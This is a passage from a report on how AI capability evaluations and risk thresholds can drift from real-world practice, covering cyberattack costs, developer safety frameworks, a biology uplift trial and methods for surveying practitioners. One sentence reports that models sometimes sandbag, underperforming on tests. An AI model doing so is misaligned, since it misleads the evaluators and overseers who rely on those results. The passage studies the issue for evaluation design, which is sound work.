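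A little arithmetic shows why puzzle scores can miss this change. If an attacker has a budget B, each attempt costs c and each succeeds with probability p, the expected number of break-ins is

B × p / c

Suppose that an attempt costs $100 and succeeds 1% of the time. A budget of $10,000 then pays for 100 attempts and produces one break-in on average. If AI reduces the cost to $2 without making any attempt more likely to succeed, the same budget produces 50. The score on a benchmark of difficult puzzles would not change, because it measures something like the success rate against difficult targets. The cost of each solved puzzle, which Kassianik and colleagues report, does reflect the cost per attempt, but only for attacks on undefended puzzles, not on an ordinary company with an unpatched server and a security team.

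Evaluators also tend to test the newest models, while many attackers use older or cheaper ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. AISI points out that anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and run it unobserved. A leading model's score is therefore more useful as a forecast of what criminals could have in about half a year than as a description of attacks today.

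On that reading, Zero Energy matters even though recent attacks have been unoriginal. The models that solved it devised new techniques that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC had expected AI mainly to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency. By December, the agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) described a larger change. Hard tests can give early warning of new kinds of attack, but only tests on ordinary, imperfectly maintained networks, with costs and defenders included, can measure the growth in familiar ones.

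## How outdated tests distort risk assessment

Developers test a new model's abilities, including hacking, to decide how tightly to control it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so it needed stronger safeguards. If a test no longer matches how attackers work, the developer may release a dangerous model with too little protection or withhold a useful one from people who need it.

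### From a score to a decision

A risk threshold is a capability level that a developer or regulator has said must trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Getting from a test score to a decision about a threshold takes several inferences. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of hacking puzzles.

The developer first infers from the puzzle score that the model is good at breaking into computers. This assumes that the puzzles can stand in for real attacks and that the score shows the most the model can do. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls these assumptions proxy task validity and adequate elicitation. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, for example with better instructions, more tools or more computing time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models sometimes do worse in tests than elsewhere, which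 researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments.

The developer then has to connect the ability to a scenario of harm that specifies who would use the model, with what training and equipment, and against whom. This step depends on Barnett and Thiergart's third assumption, comprehensive threat modelling, which is that evaluators have considered every important route to the harm. A list of routes from 2024 may omit those that newer tools have opened.

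Next, the developer compares the scenario with a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons at systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with potentially catastrophic results. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

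Neither definition includes a test score. Anthropic's depends on what people can do with the model, and OpenAI's depends on targets being well protected, which most puzzles are not. Someone therefore has to judge whether the tests support the scenario the threshold describes. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will be decisive. This lets the company drop an outdated test, but it also makes its conclusions harder for outsiders to predict or check.

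The last inference is from the threshold to an action. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches a Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. This assumes that the threshold is at the right level and that the safeguards would stop the people in the scenario.

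Small doubts at each step add up. If, for illustration, each of the four inferences had an independent 90% chance of being sound, the whole chain would have only a 66% chance of holding. OpenAI warned in its audit of coding tests that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify their assumptions, although they believe that many can't yet be justified well.

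### What official guidance asks of evaluations

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains detailed requirements for testing general-purpose AI (GPAI). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how its practices align with the code and with Californian law.

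Developers who sign the code promise that their main evaluations of severe risks will have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are accurate within the test setting, external validity means that they are a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside it, and reproducibility means that other researchers can obtain the same results. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed the same three standards for EU evaluations, plus a fourth, portability.

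The code's rules on elicitation require evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and to match the way people are expected to use the model, including its tools. A hacking test that withheld an agent program that criminals commonly use would therefore not meet these rules.

The code is less specific about keeping up with changes in a profession. It requires evaluation teams to have subject knowledge and suggests three years' work in a relevant field as one qualification, but doesn't specify how recent that work must be. Signatories can demonstrate external validity by, for example, documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. A developer could document that its test leaves out attackers' current tools without knowing how much this affects the result.

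Bengio and colleagues doubt that current evaluations can meet such standards. They describe an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and performance in the real world, and give three reasons for it. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to, good scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use, and nobody can anticipate every failure. In one study they cite, researchers trained models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

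### When failing a test is reassuring

Rule-out evidence is a test result used to argue that a system cannot do something dangerous. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. Such a finding could have major consequences. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

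Failing a test is reassuring only if any system that could take someone through the easiest real route to the harm would also pass the test. If the test is harder than that route, or requires a skill that the route doesn't, a system can fail it and still be dangerous. Conversely, a system that passes a test easier than the real work may still be unable to do the work.

| | Test easier than the easiest real route | Test harder than the easiest real route |
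|---|---|---|
| **System fails** | Danger ruled out | Danger not ruled out |
| **System passes** | Danger not established | Danger established |

A pass or a failure on a test exactly as hard as the real route would settle the question, but evaluators can seldom be sure they have such a test. The table also depends on evaluators having drawn out the system's full ability, since a failure may otherwise reflect only poor instructions.

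When evaluators write a test, it may be easier than any real attack. If criminals later find a simpler method, the unchanged test may be harder than what they now have to do. Models that fail it will look as safe as before, even though some may be able to help with the simpler method.

In an invented example, a developer has promised to add strong safeguards if a model raises a criminal group's chance of breaking into a hospital's network by at least 10 percentage points. The developer's test requires the group to write new attack software and forbids ready-made software, which criminals can now rent. The last column assumes that 50 groups each attack once.

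| Route | Success without the model | Success with the model | Increase | Extra break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write new software (tested) | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 1.5 |
| Rent software (not tested) | 8% | 30% | 22 points | 11 |

The developer sees an increase of 3 points and releases the model without the safeguards. The true increase is 22 points, more than twice the threshold, and hospitals suffer 11 extra break-ins instead of the expected one or two.

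However, an easier route doesn't always make the decision wrong. If groups with rented software succeeded 28% of the time without the model, the model would add only 2 percentage points. Hospitals would be in far more danger than the test suggested, but the model would account for little of it. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and technologies already pose. To estimate it, evaluators have to measure how often groups succeed by the new route with and without the model.

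### Biology: expert answers and novice hands

In biology, AI has scored high on written tests but had a disappointing result in a laboratory trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, note that leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. These benchmarks include the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, which consist of short tasks on a computer. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

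Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main methods. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and researchers use it to carry genes into cells. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request.

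The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the people with language models, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of the people without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That difference narrowly missed significance overall but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session.

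This result is much weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but only nine people in the whole trial finished the core tasks. If the models had nearly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

The researchers therefore combined all five tasks in a statistical model after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The people with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These results are fairly good evidence against a very large benefit for novices, but not against a moderate one. Experts haven't agreed on how much help for novices would be dangerous, so even a precise estimate wouldn't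 show by itself whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the written benchmark scores and the laboratory results. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials. Participants may also have benefited less from the models than a skilled user would. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

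The written tests are easier than the work, so a high score on them doesn't show that the danger is real. The trial would rule out the danger only if its conditions were no harder than those of the easiest real route, but some were easier and others harder. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and simplified tasks, none of which an attacker could count on. But they worked alone, could not ask anyone for help or study at home, and had to stop after eight weeks.

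The trial also does not show how much risk newer models pose. Participants mainly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. More capable models have since replaced all of these, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They also point to specialized biology models that make fewer of the errors that held participants back.

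The risk from skilled users is a separate question because they can phrase better requests and discard bad advice. Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns a well-resourced team that, without AI help, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A trial of undergraduates, however large, provides almost no evidence about such a team.

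The trial also showed that experts can badly misjudge which tasks are hard. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed had predicted that 12% of the participants without AI would complete the core tasks, nearly twice the actual share. But growing cells proved easier than they expected, even though biologists traditionally learn it in person from a colleague. An evaluator who relies on expert opinion to judge whether a test is harder than the real route could therefore err in either direction.

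### Errors in both directions

In each field covered so far, some mismatches make a risk look larger than it is, while others hide part of it.

| Field | Mismatch between test and practice | Risk in question | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air combat | The simulator gave the AI exact data about its opponent | An enemy's AI pilots | Looks larger |
| Military decisions | Crisis games never give the model an out-of-date record | Strikes on the wrong target | Looks smaller |
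| Medicine | Exam questions supply all the symptoms | Bad advice to patients | Looks smaller |
| Programming | Programs accept patches that maintainers would reject | AI that automates AI research | Looks larger |
| Cybersecurity | Puzzle scores ignore the falling cost of each attack | Criminal break-ins | Looks smaller |

A test that overstates a model's ability can overstate some risks and understate others. As a model becomes more capable, the danger of misuse usually grows, but the danger of mistakes usually shrinks. An inflated coding score can therefore make a model seem both closer to automating AI research and safer to put in charge of a hospital's software. Evaluators need to specify which harm they mean before they say that an error is on the safe side.

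### When a simple test is good enough

Simple tests can give early warning with little effort. If a model can't answer basic questions about growing cells, it is unlikely to guide a novice through the work, and developers can learn this without an eight-week laboratory study. Once models start to pass, developers know to prepare a more realistic test. Under the EU code, signatories similarly run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, for example after a certain amount of training, and use the results to help decide when a fuller assessment is necessary.

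A test gives early warning of a harm as long as causing that harm requires the ability being tested. The test stops giving that warning when a tool can supply the ability instead, as a calculator does arithmetic for a bookkeeper.

Simple tests also make models easy to compare. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, a signatory can skip parts of the assessment if a new model is similar to one already judged safe. The new model must score no higher on up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks, and the signatory must not know of any other difference or foresee any new scenario that would materially increase the risk. The scores only have to show that the new model is no more capable than the old one.

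Judging a new model safe by comparing it with an older one carries over any error in the older model's assessment. If criminals find an easier route that makes the older model dangerous, a new model with equal scores is probably dangerous too. The code partly allows for this. If the older model no longer counts as safe, the signatory has six months to find another model for comparison or do the full assessment.

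A comparison can use a measure that doesn't resemble any job. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a shared threshold. Perplexity could be a consistent way to decide when safety checks are due, but it can't show whether a model would help someone cause a particular harm.

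Developers can also allow for a test's faults with a safety margin, and the EU code requires one. For example, if evaluators believe that models become dangerous at a score of 60, they might add safeguards at 40. The 20-point margin leaves room for noisy scores and for users who find somewhat better instructions. But if a new tool lets people cause the same harm with a model that scores 30, a model that scores 35 will be dangerous but still count as safe. Evaluators therefore have to base the margin on evidence about current practice and recalculate it when practice changes.

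### Thresholds defined by a job

Some thresholds refer to a whole job, and AI can change that job before it reaches the threshold. Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model can replace a junior researcher. When it makes the promise, a junior researcher spends 40 hours on a typical project: 24 writing code, 8 designing experiments and 8 checking results. AI then takes over all the coding.

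The model now does 60% of the original job. But junior researchers have stopped coding and spend all their time on design and checking, so the model does 0% of their current job. Each project now takes 16 hours of a researcher's time, so each researcher can complete 2.5 times as many projects as before. A developer that used the current job description would conclude that the model was far below the threshold, even though research had already sped up.

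Keeping the original job description avoids this problem but creates others. A model might do everything a junior researcher did in 2023 but still lack the skills that now limit the pace of research, so the threshold would trigger too early. Evaluators would also need people to do the old job without AI for comparison, and METR has already had trouble recruiting programmers to work without it.

Anthropic has two tests for automated AI research, and a model needs to meet only one. The first requires that models be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. No model could meet this by taking over a single task such as coding. But what the test requires still changes as the job changes, because the staff will always be doing whatever AI can't yet do well enough.

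The second test is met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen under those conditions. If normal progress multiplied a model's effective computing power by 9 each year, doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one and multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. This test is much stricter than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice as much research work doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. The researchers in the example might not meet it, even with 2.5 times their former output.

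The second test doesn't depend on anyone's job description, so changes in the staff's work don't affect its result. Its warning may come late, though. Anthropic can act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one, but if it waits to observe one, the acceleration it is worried about will already have happened. The comparison also becomes harder to make as AI contributes more, because fewer people can remember or measure how fast research would go without AI.

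Anthropic uses a partly fixed baseline in its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It asks whether a team would have needed a leading specialist if, for example, the best AI models available were those from 2023. This keeps the next model from looking harmless just because it adds little to what a team can already do with a 2026 model. But evaluators then have to estimate what the team could have done with tools that hardly anyone still uses.

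OpenAI's proposal for shared safety checks would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and would let the limits change as confidence in safety improves and human abilities grow. Developers would have to decide whether human abilities include what people can do with AI. If so, each more capable model could raise the limit for the next one.

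## How to find out what practitioners do now

Evaluators need to know how people work today, including how they use AI, before they can tell whether an AI system matches what those people do. Professional licensing bodies have a similar problem, because an exam based on last decade's duties may pass candidates who can't do the current ones. They address it with a practice analysis, a systematic survey of what people in the profession do, and use the results to decide what the exam should contain.

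### How American regulators survey nurses

The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) prepares the licensing exam for registered nurses in the United States. It usually repeats its practice analysis every three years, because health care changes quickly. NCSBN's *2024 RN Practice Analysis* (2025) describes these steps:

1. A panel of ten nurses, who either worked with new nurses or were new themselves, listed 149 activities. They used job descriptions, earlier lists and logs in which new nurses had recorded what they did.
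2. NCSBN emailed a survey to 23,747 people, chosen at random from those who had recently passed the exam. Each person received only 24 or 25 of the activities.
3. For each activity, the nurses reported how many times they had done it on their last working day, from 0 to "5 times or more". They also rated its importance for patient safety from 1 to 5.
4. NCSBN then surveyed some of the people who had not replied, to see whether their answers differed.

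NCSBN received 3,897 usable replies, a response rate of 16.5%. People who did not reply at first but answered a second survey gave similar ratings, which is reassuring, but those who ignored both surveys may differ.

The next step is to convert the ratings into exam weights. If an activity has average frequency f and average importance i, a simple weight is f × i divided by the sum of f × i for all activities. The example below applies this formula to an exam covering only four activities. The ratings are NCSBN's, but the exam and the formula are only illustrations.

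| Activity | Frequency (f) | Importance (i) | f × i | Weight (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing infection | 4.88 | 4.85 | 23.7 | 42% |
| Documenting care in approved terms | 4.67 | 4.35 | 20.3 | 36% |
| Acknowledging and documenting errors and near misses | 2.11 | 4.61 | 9.7 | 17% |
| Care and education after childbirth | 0.59 | 3.68 | 2.2 | 4% |

Frequency largely determines these weights, because nurses rate almost every activity as important. Across all 149 activities, average importance ranged only from 3.35 to 4.91, while average frequency ranged from 0.59 to 4.88. If importance alone set the weights, documenting errors would rise from 17% to 26% of the exam and care after childbirth from 4% to 21%. Multiplying importance by frequency may therefore give too little weight to rare disasters for an evaluator who worries about them.

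The frequency for care after childbirth is also low because few nurses do this work. Only 28.8% of nurses said it applied where they worked, and those nurses did it 2.05 times a day on average. NCSBN counted everyone else as zero, which brought the average down to 0.59 (0.288 × 2.05). That average suits an exam for all nurses, but an evaluator testing an AI system for a maternity ward would need the 2.05 figure.

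The expert panel assumed that every new nurse's job involved following the rules for using restraints, but about a quarter of the nurses said theirs never did. Measurement Research Associates, a testing firm in Chicago, suggests that practitioners may be the best judges of how often they do a task, while experts may be better at judging how critical it is. The firm also says that cheap and expensive methods often produce very similar results, which is encouraging for AI evaluators who can't survey 23,747 people.

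NCSBN also asked how many hours the nurses had spent on eight broad kinds of activity. The answers added up to about 42 hours in a shift of about 12.5, because nurses do several things at once, such as teaching a patient while giving medication. NCSBN divided each figure by the total, so 6.38 hours spent managing care became 15.1% of the work. Evaluators could do the same for programmers, whose hours also overlap when they run several AI agents at once.

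A practice analysis can detect real change. NCSBN (2016) reported that an analysis about six years earlier had shown a shift away from acute care, and that the exam questions had changed since. Every question must be linked to an activity or knowledge that the surveys have confirmed. More often the changes are small. Between 2021 and 2024, no kind of activity gained or lost more than 0.6 percentage points of nurses' time. ATI (2026), a test-preparation company, found that NCSBN had reworded or moved some activities in the new exam blueprint but removed none for registered nurses.

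NCSBN ran its survey in spring 2024 and published the results a year later. That is fast enough for nursing, which changes slowly, but would be too slow for programming, where many people changed how they worked within a single year. Evaluators therefore need quicker sources too.

### Usage logs

Companies that run AI models keep records of what people ask them to do. Anthropic has published analyses of these records as its Economic Index. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymized conversations, including how complex the task was, how much freedom the user gave Claude and whether Claude succeeded. Claude can only judge success from the conversation, so it may count a report as a success even if the user later threw it away.

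Earlier editions used samples from a single week, but for the June edition Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An evaluator who built a test from that week's logs would include far too much tax work.

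Logs can also show a change in format that a list of tasks would miss. When people ask Claude for a blog post or article in its chat window or in Cowork, another Anthropic product, the median conversation that produces one has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median session that produces one has a single human prompt. The requests are similar, but a test with one instruction and one answer would represent only how people work in Claude Code.

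The main weakness of logs is that they contain only the work people bring to the AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 sessions in which researchers used Claude. Data analysis made up 33.7% of their Claude sessions and 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions, but Anthropic estimated that it took only 27.6% of their working time. Surveyed scientists also ranked generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. A test of research ability weighted by the Claude Code logs would overweight data analysis by about 20 percentage points.

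Logs also don't reliably show who is doing the work. Anthropic matches each conversation to the occupation that typically does that task, so it classifies a manager's request for software as a programmer's task. In a survey for the June edition, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions.

Few outsiders can check these figures. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data and often publish analyses that answer the companies' own questions. Outside researchers can use public collections of conversations, but these contain more casual use. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of Claude's logs and analyze the data, which Anthropic still collected.

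### Records of finished work

Programmers leave unusually good records, because code repositories store every change with its author and date. Epoch AI used these records to study how much OpenAI's engineers produce in a day. It examined 7,524 changes merged into the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026, and focused on 41 core contributors. Three language models estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate for each change and added up each contributor's hours for each day.

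In the second quarter of 2025, 2% of these working days contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided. A year later, the figure was 8%. The 2% represents only two of 101 days, so the next quarter's figure, 0.7% of 422 days, is a firmer starting point.

The trend is more reliable than the figures. The three models ranked the changes by size in much the same order, but for a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimate were twice the true time, a "24-hour" day would contain only 12 hours of work. The rise would still be real as long as the error stayed constant. It would be exaggerated if, for example, AI-written code had become longer and the models rated longer code as harder when it wasn't.

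Epoch AI treats its result as an upper limit on the time AI saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The records also leave out abandoned attempts, design discussions and the time spent reading other people's code. The engineers studied build a coding agent, so they are not typical programmers.

A repository doesn't always show how someone made a change. Some coding agents label their changes, and METR estimated that Claude Code made about 4% of all changes on GitHub in early 2026. The figure is a useful sign of growth, but it excludes AI-written code that programmers submitted without a label.

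Counts of finished work are also easy to misread when people have a reason to raise them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise, which suggests that the developers hadn't simply submitted worse code. But developers can also reach such a target by splitting one change into two, and the firm wouldn't reverse a change if nobody had noticed its faults.

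Findings also depend on which stage of work an evaluator examines. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in software releases. An evaluator who looked only at code could conclude that programmers' output had nearly tripled. Releases may have grown less because reviewing, testing and deciding what to build now hold them up.

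### Asking practitioners

Logs and repositories don't show what practitioners count as good work. For *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (2025), Li, Hagar and colleagues asked 23 people from journalism to help design AI evaluations for their field. Before a one-day workshop, the participants rated from 1 to 7 how important it was to test AI on various journalistic tasks and values. The researchers used these ratings and earlier research to choose six tasks, such as summarization and fact-checking, and six values, such as accuracy and accountability.

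Groups of three or four then spent 90 minutes on each topic. For a task, they discussed how they had used AI and how they would judge its performance. For a value, they discussed how an AI system might violate it and how to test for that. The researchers took notes instead of recording the discussions, so participants could speak without worrying about their employers' disclosure rules.

The study's participants found it hard to turn a task into something measurable, to match the measures to journalistic values and to balance the needs of different people in a newsroom. Counting how often journalists ask for summaries would not reveal these problems. However, the study is a weak guide to how journalists generally work. The researchers invited people who already had experience with AI tools for news, so those who avoid such tools were missing. Only three of the 23 participants had "reporter"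 in their job title, and five worked at universities.

Larger surveys can still under-represent some groups. Anthropic's survey for the June index covered about 9,700 Claude users, but about 30% of them worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Only 12% were women. People in construction, food service and transport were also under-represented, as they are in Claude's logs.

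People can also be wrong about their own work, as METR found when developers expected AI to speed them up and it slowed them down. Answers about what someone did yesterday are more reliable than answers about how much AI helps, but they can also be inaccurate. The nurses in NCSBN's survey reported acknowledging and documenting errors or near misses an average of 2.11 times on their last working day. That is surprisingly often, so some may have been describing their readiness to report an error.

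### What AI companies measure about themselves

AI companies can combine logs, code records and staff interviews for the same group of people, which outsiders seldom can. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. The researchers followed the same employees over time and saw output rise as each person adopted new AI tools. This makes it less likely that hiring more productive people explains the rise, though employees may have adopted the tools just as they took on more work.

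Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. This is more informative for test designers than the 6-to-1 ratio, which doesn't measure how much useful work agents do. Employees have responded to the volume of output by building tools to monitor the agents. Hiring managers now put more emphasis on judgement and autonomy, and less on technical expertise. So supervising agents has become a substantial part of some jobs, and a test in which a person works with one chatbot leaves out most of that work.

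*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported a Google DeepMind figure that about 88% of code changes at the company still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. Both can be true because an engineer can direct an agent without writing any code. But "steer or contribute" could cover anything from a one-line correction to days of joint work. To choose a realistic test format, an evaluator would need to know how often engineers step in and what they do.

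These companies may show what other workplaces will look like in a year or two, which is the main reason Wilmers and colleagues give for studying Anthropic. But the companies are a poor guide to workplaces today. They also choose what to publish, and they have an interest in the result. For example, a company may want evidence that its AI agents are productive so it can sell them, or that people are still in control so it can reassure regulators.

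### Attackers and armed forces

Evaluators can't survey criminals, so they have to learn about criminal methods mainly from the damage those methods cause. Psychologists study ordinary jobs with a related method, the critical incident technique, which John Flanagan described in 1954 after using it in the American military. He asked people to describe occasions when they had been especially effective or ineffective, and used their accounts to work out what the job required. The method is good at finding difficult decisions but misses routine work, because people don't usually remember uneventful days as incidents.

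A good report on a cyberattack can show how the intruders got in, which tools they used, how long they stayed and what stopped them. Test designers need these details, which a count of attacks doesn't provide. The NCSC, for example, could tell from recent cases that attackers were using AI to exploit known weaknesses faster. But investigators work from the traces an attacker leaves, and a program written with AI may look the same as one written without it. Victims may also keep quiet to protect their reputation, and some never learn of the break-in.

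These gaps can badly distort estimates of how often attackers use AI. Suppose that criminals carry out 1,000 break-ins, 300 of them with AI, and that the AI-assisted ones are easier to detect, so investigators learn of 20% of them but only 10% of the others. The investigators then have 60 reports of break-ins with AI and 70 without, and conclude that 46% involve AI when the true share is 30%. If AI instead helped attackers hide, the reports would understate its use, and an evaluator who sees only the reports can't tell which is happening.

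Armed forces study their own work through after-action reviews, in which participants compare what they planned with what happened and discuss why. Such a review can reveal a failure that no test designer would have thought of, like the one press accounts describe at Minab, where an analyst's correction was not in the target database. But a single case can't show how often officers come across outdated records or how many they catch in time, because mistakes corrected before a strike seldom become public.

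Secrecy further limits what outsiders can learn, as it has with the Pentagon's Minab inquiry and the result of the X-62A's dogfight. Governments also have reasons to release successes and withhold failures. Evaluators with security clearance could use the full reviews to design tests, but outsiders couldn't then check whether the tests matched the reviews.

### Using one source to check another

| Source | Speed | Who or what it misses | Likely bias |
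|---|---|---|---|
| Practice analysis | Slow: usually every three years for American nurses | People who don't reply | Almost everything looks important |
| Usage logs | Fast: daily samples | Work done without that company's AI | Too much of whatever people use AI for |
| Code repositories | Fast: every merged change | Discussion, review and abandoned work | More output can look like more value |
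| Interviews and workshops | Weeks or months | Most of the profession | Enthusiasts are more likely to take part |
| Company measurements | Fast, but published irregularly | Ordinary workplaces | The company chooses what to release |
| Incident reports | Days to years | Undetected attacks and routine work | Visible failures dominate |

Two sources are most useful together when they have different faults. Anthropic linked its survey to up to 20 recent sessions from each respondent, and compared what people said AI could do in their jobs with what its logs showed people doing with Claude. The two rose and fell together across occupations, which suggests that both pick up real differences between jobs. But the survey figures were consistently higher. Anthropic suggests this is because not everyone in an occupation does all its tasks, and because the survey mostly reached people who use AI a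 lot. The survey figures may also include tasks that people know AI can do but prefer to do alone. An evaluator couldn't tell from either figure alone how much of a job people now hand over.

When two sources have opposite biases, the true answer should lie between their estimates. METR considers the time savings in its second trial a likely lower bound, because the keenest AI users did not take part, while Epoch AI's estimates from the Codex repository give an upper bound. These two estimates can't be combined into a range, because METR studied open-source developers from August 2025 and Epoch AI studied OpenAI's engineers up to June 2026. To get a usable range, researchers would have to apply both methods to the same people at the same time.

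Two incomplete lists can even help to estimate what is missing from both. Suppose the police know of 200 break-ins in a year, insurers know of 150, and 50 are on both lists. The insurers know of a quarter of the break-ins on the police list. If they know of a quarter of all break-ins too, the total is 150 × 4 = 600, twice the 300 that appear on at least one list. In general, if the lists contain a and b cases and share m, the estimate is

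N = a × b / m

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Large attacks are probably reported to both the police and insurers, which makes the overlap too big and the estimate too low. If so, the estimate is a minimum, but it is still closer to the true number than the count from either list.

In war, the second list may belong to the enemy. Russian records, for example, corrected American pilots' claims from the Korean War, but those records became available only decades later. A check that takes so long can't help anyone designing a test of current practice. Until such records are released, evaluators can at least compare pilots' claims with radar tracks, recordings and wreckage, where governments allow it.

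## How to keep tests in step with the work

Once evaluators know how people in an occupation work, they must decide which tasks to test, what to give the test-taker, how to grade the result and whose work to compare it with. They must also revisit these decisions as the work changes, preferably without making earlier results useless.

### Turning evidence about practice into a test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an AI agent could do a tax adviser's job. If logs and surveys show that advisers spend 40% of their time preparing returns, 35% answering clients' questions and 25% sorting out records, the test should contain those tasks in roughly those proportions. Artificial Analysis similarly weights each ability in its single-profession indexes by how often it comes up in the field's real tasks. Rare but serious problems, such as fraud investigations, need a separate score.

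The test-taker should then get the information and tools an adviser would have, with the same faults. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives agents 50 simulated tax jobs with conflicting records and incomplete instructions. In one, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly found that either date would meet the residence requirement for a valuable tax break. But it didn't warn her that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale were delayed. The agent would have received full marks on an exam question that asked only about the two dates.

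Evaluators should also grade by the standard practitioners apply. FrontierCode, for example, grades code by whether a maintainer would merge it. A tax evaluation could grade answers by whether a senior adviser would send them to the client. The human baseline should come from advisers working with their usual software, reference works and colleagues, and with an AI assistant if they usually have one. Measuring how much the assistant helps would take a separate uplift study.

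### GDPval: tasks from professionals' own work

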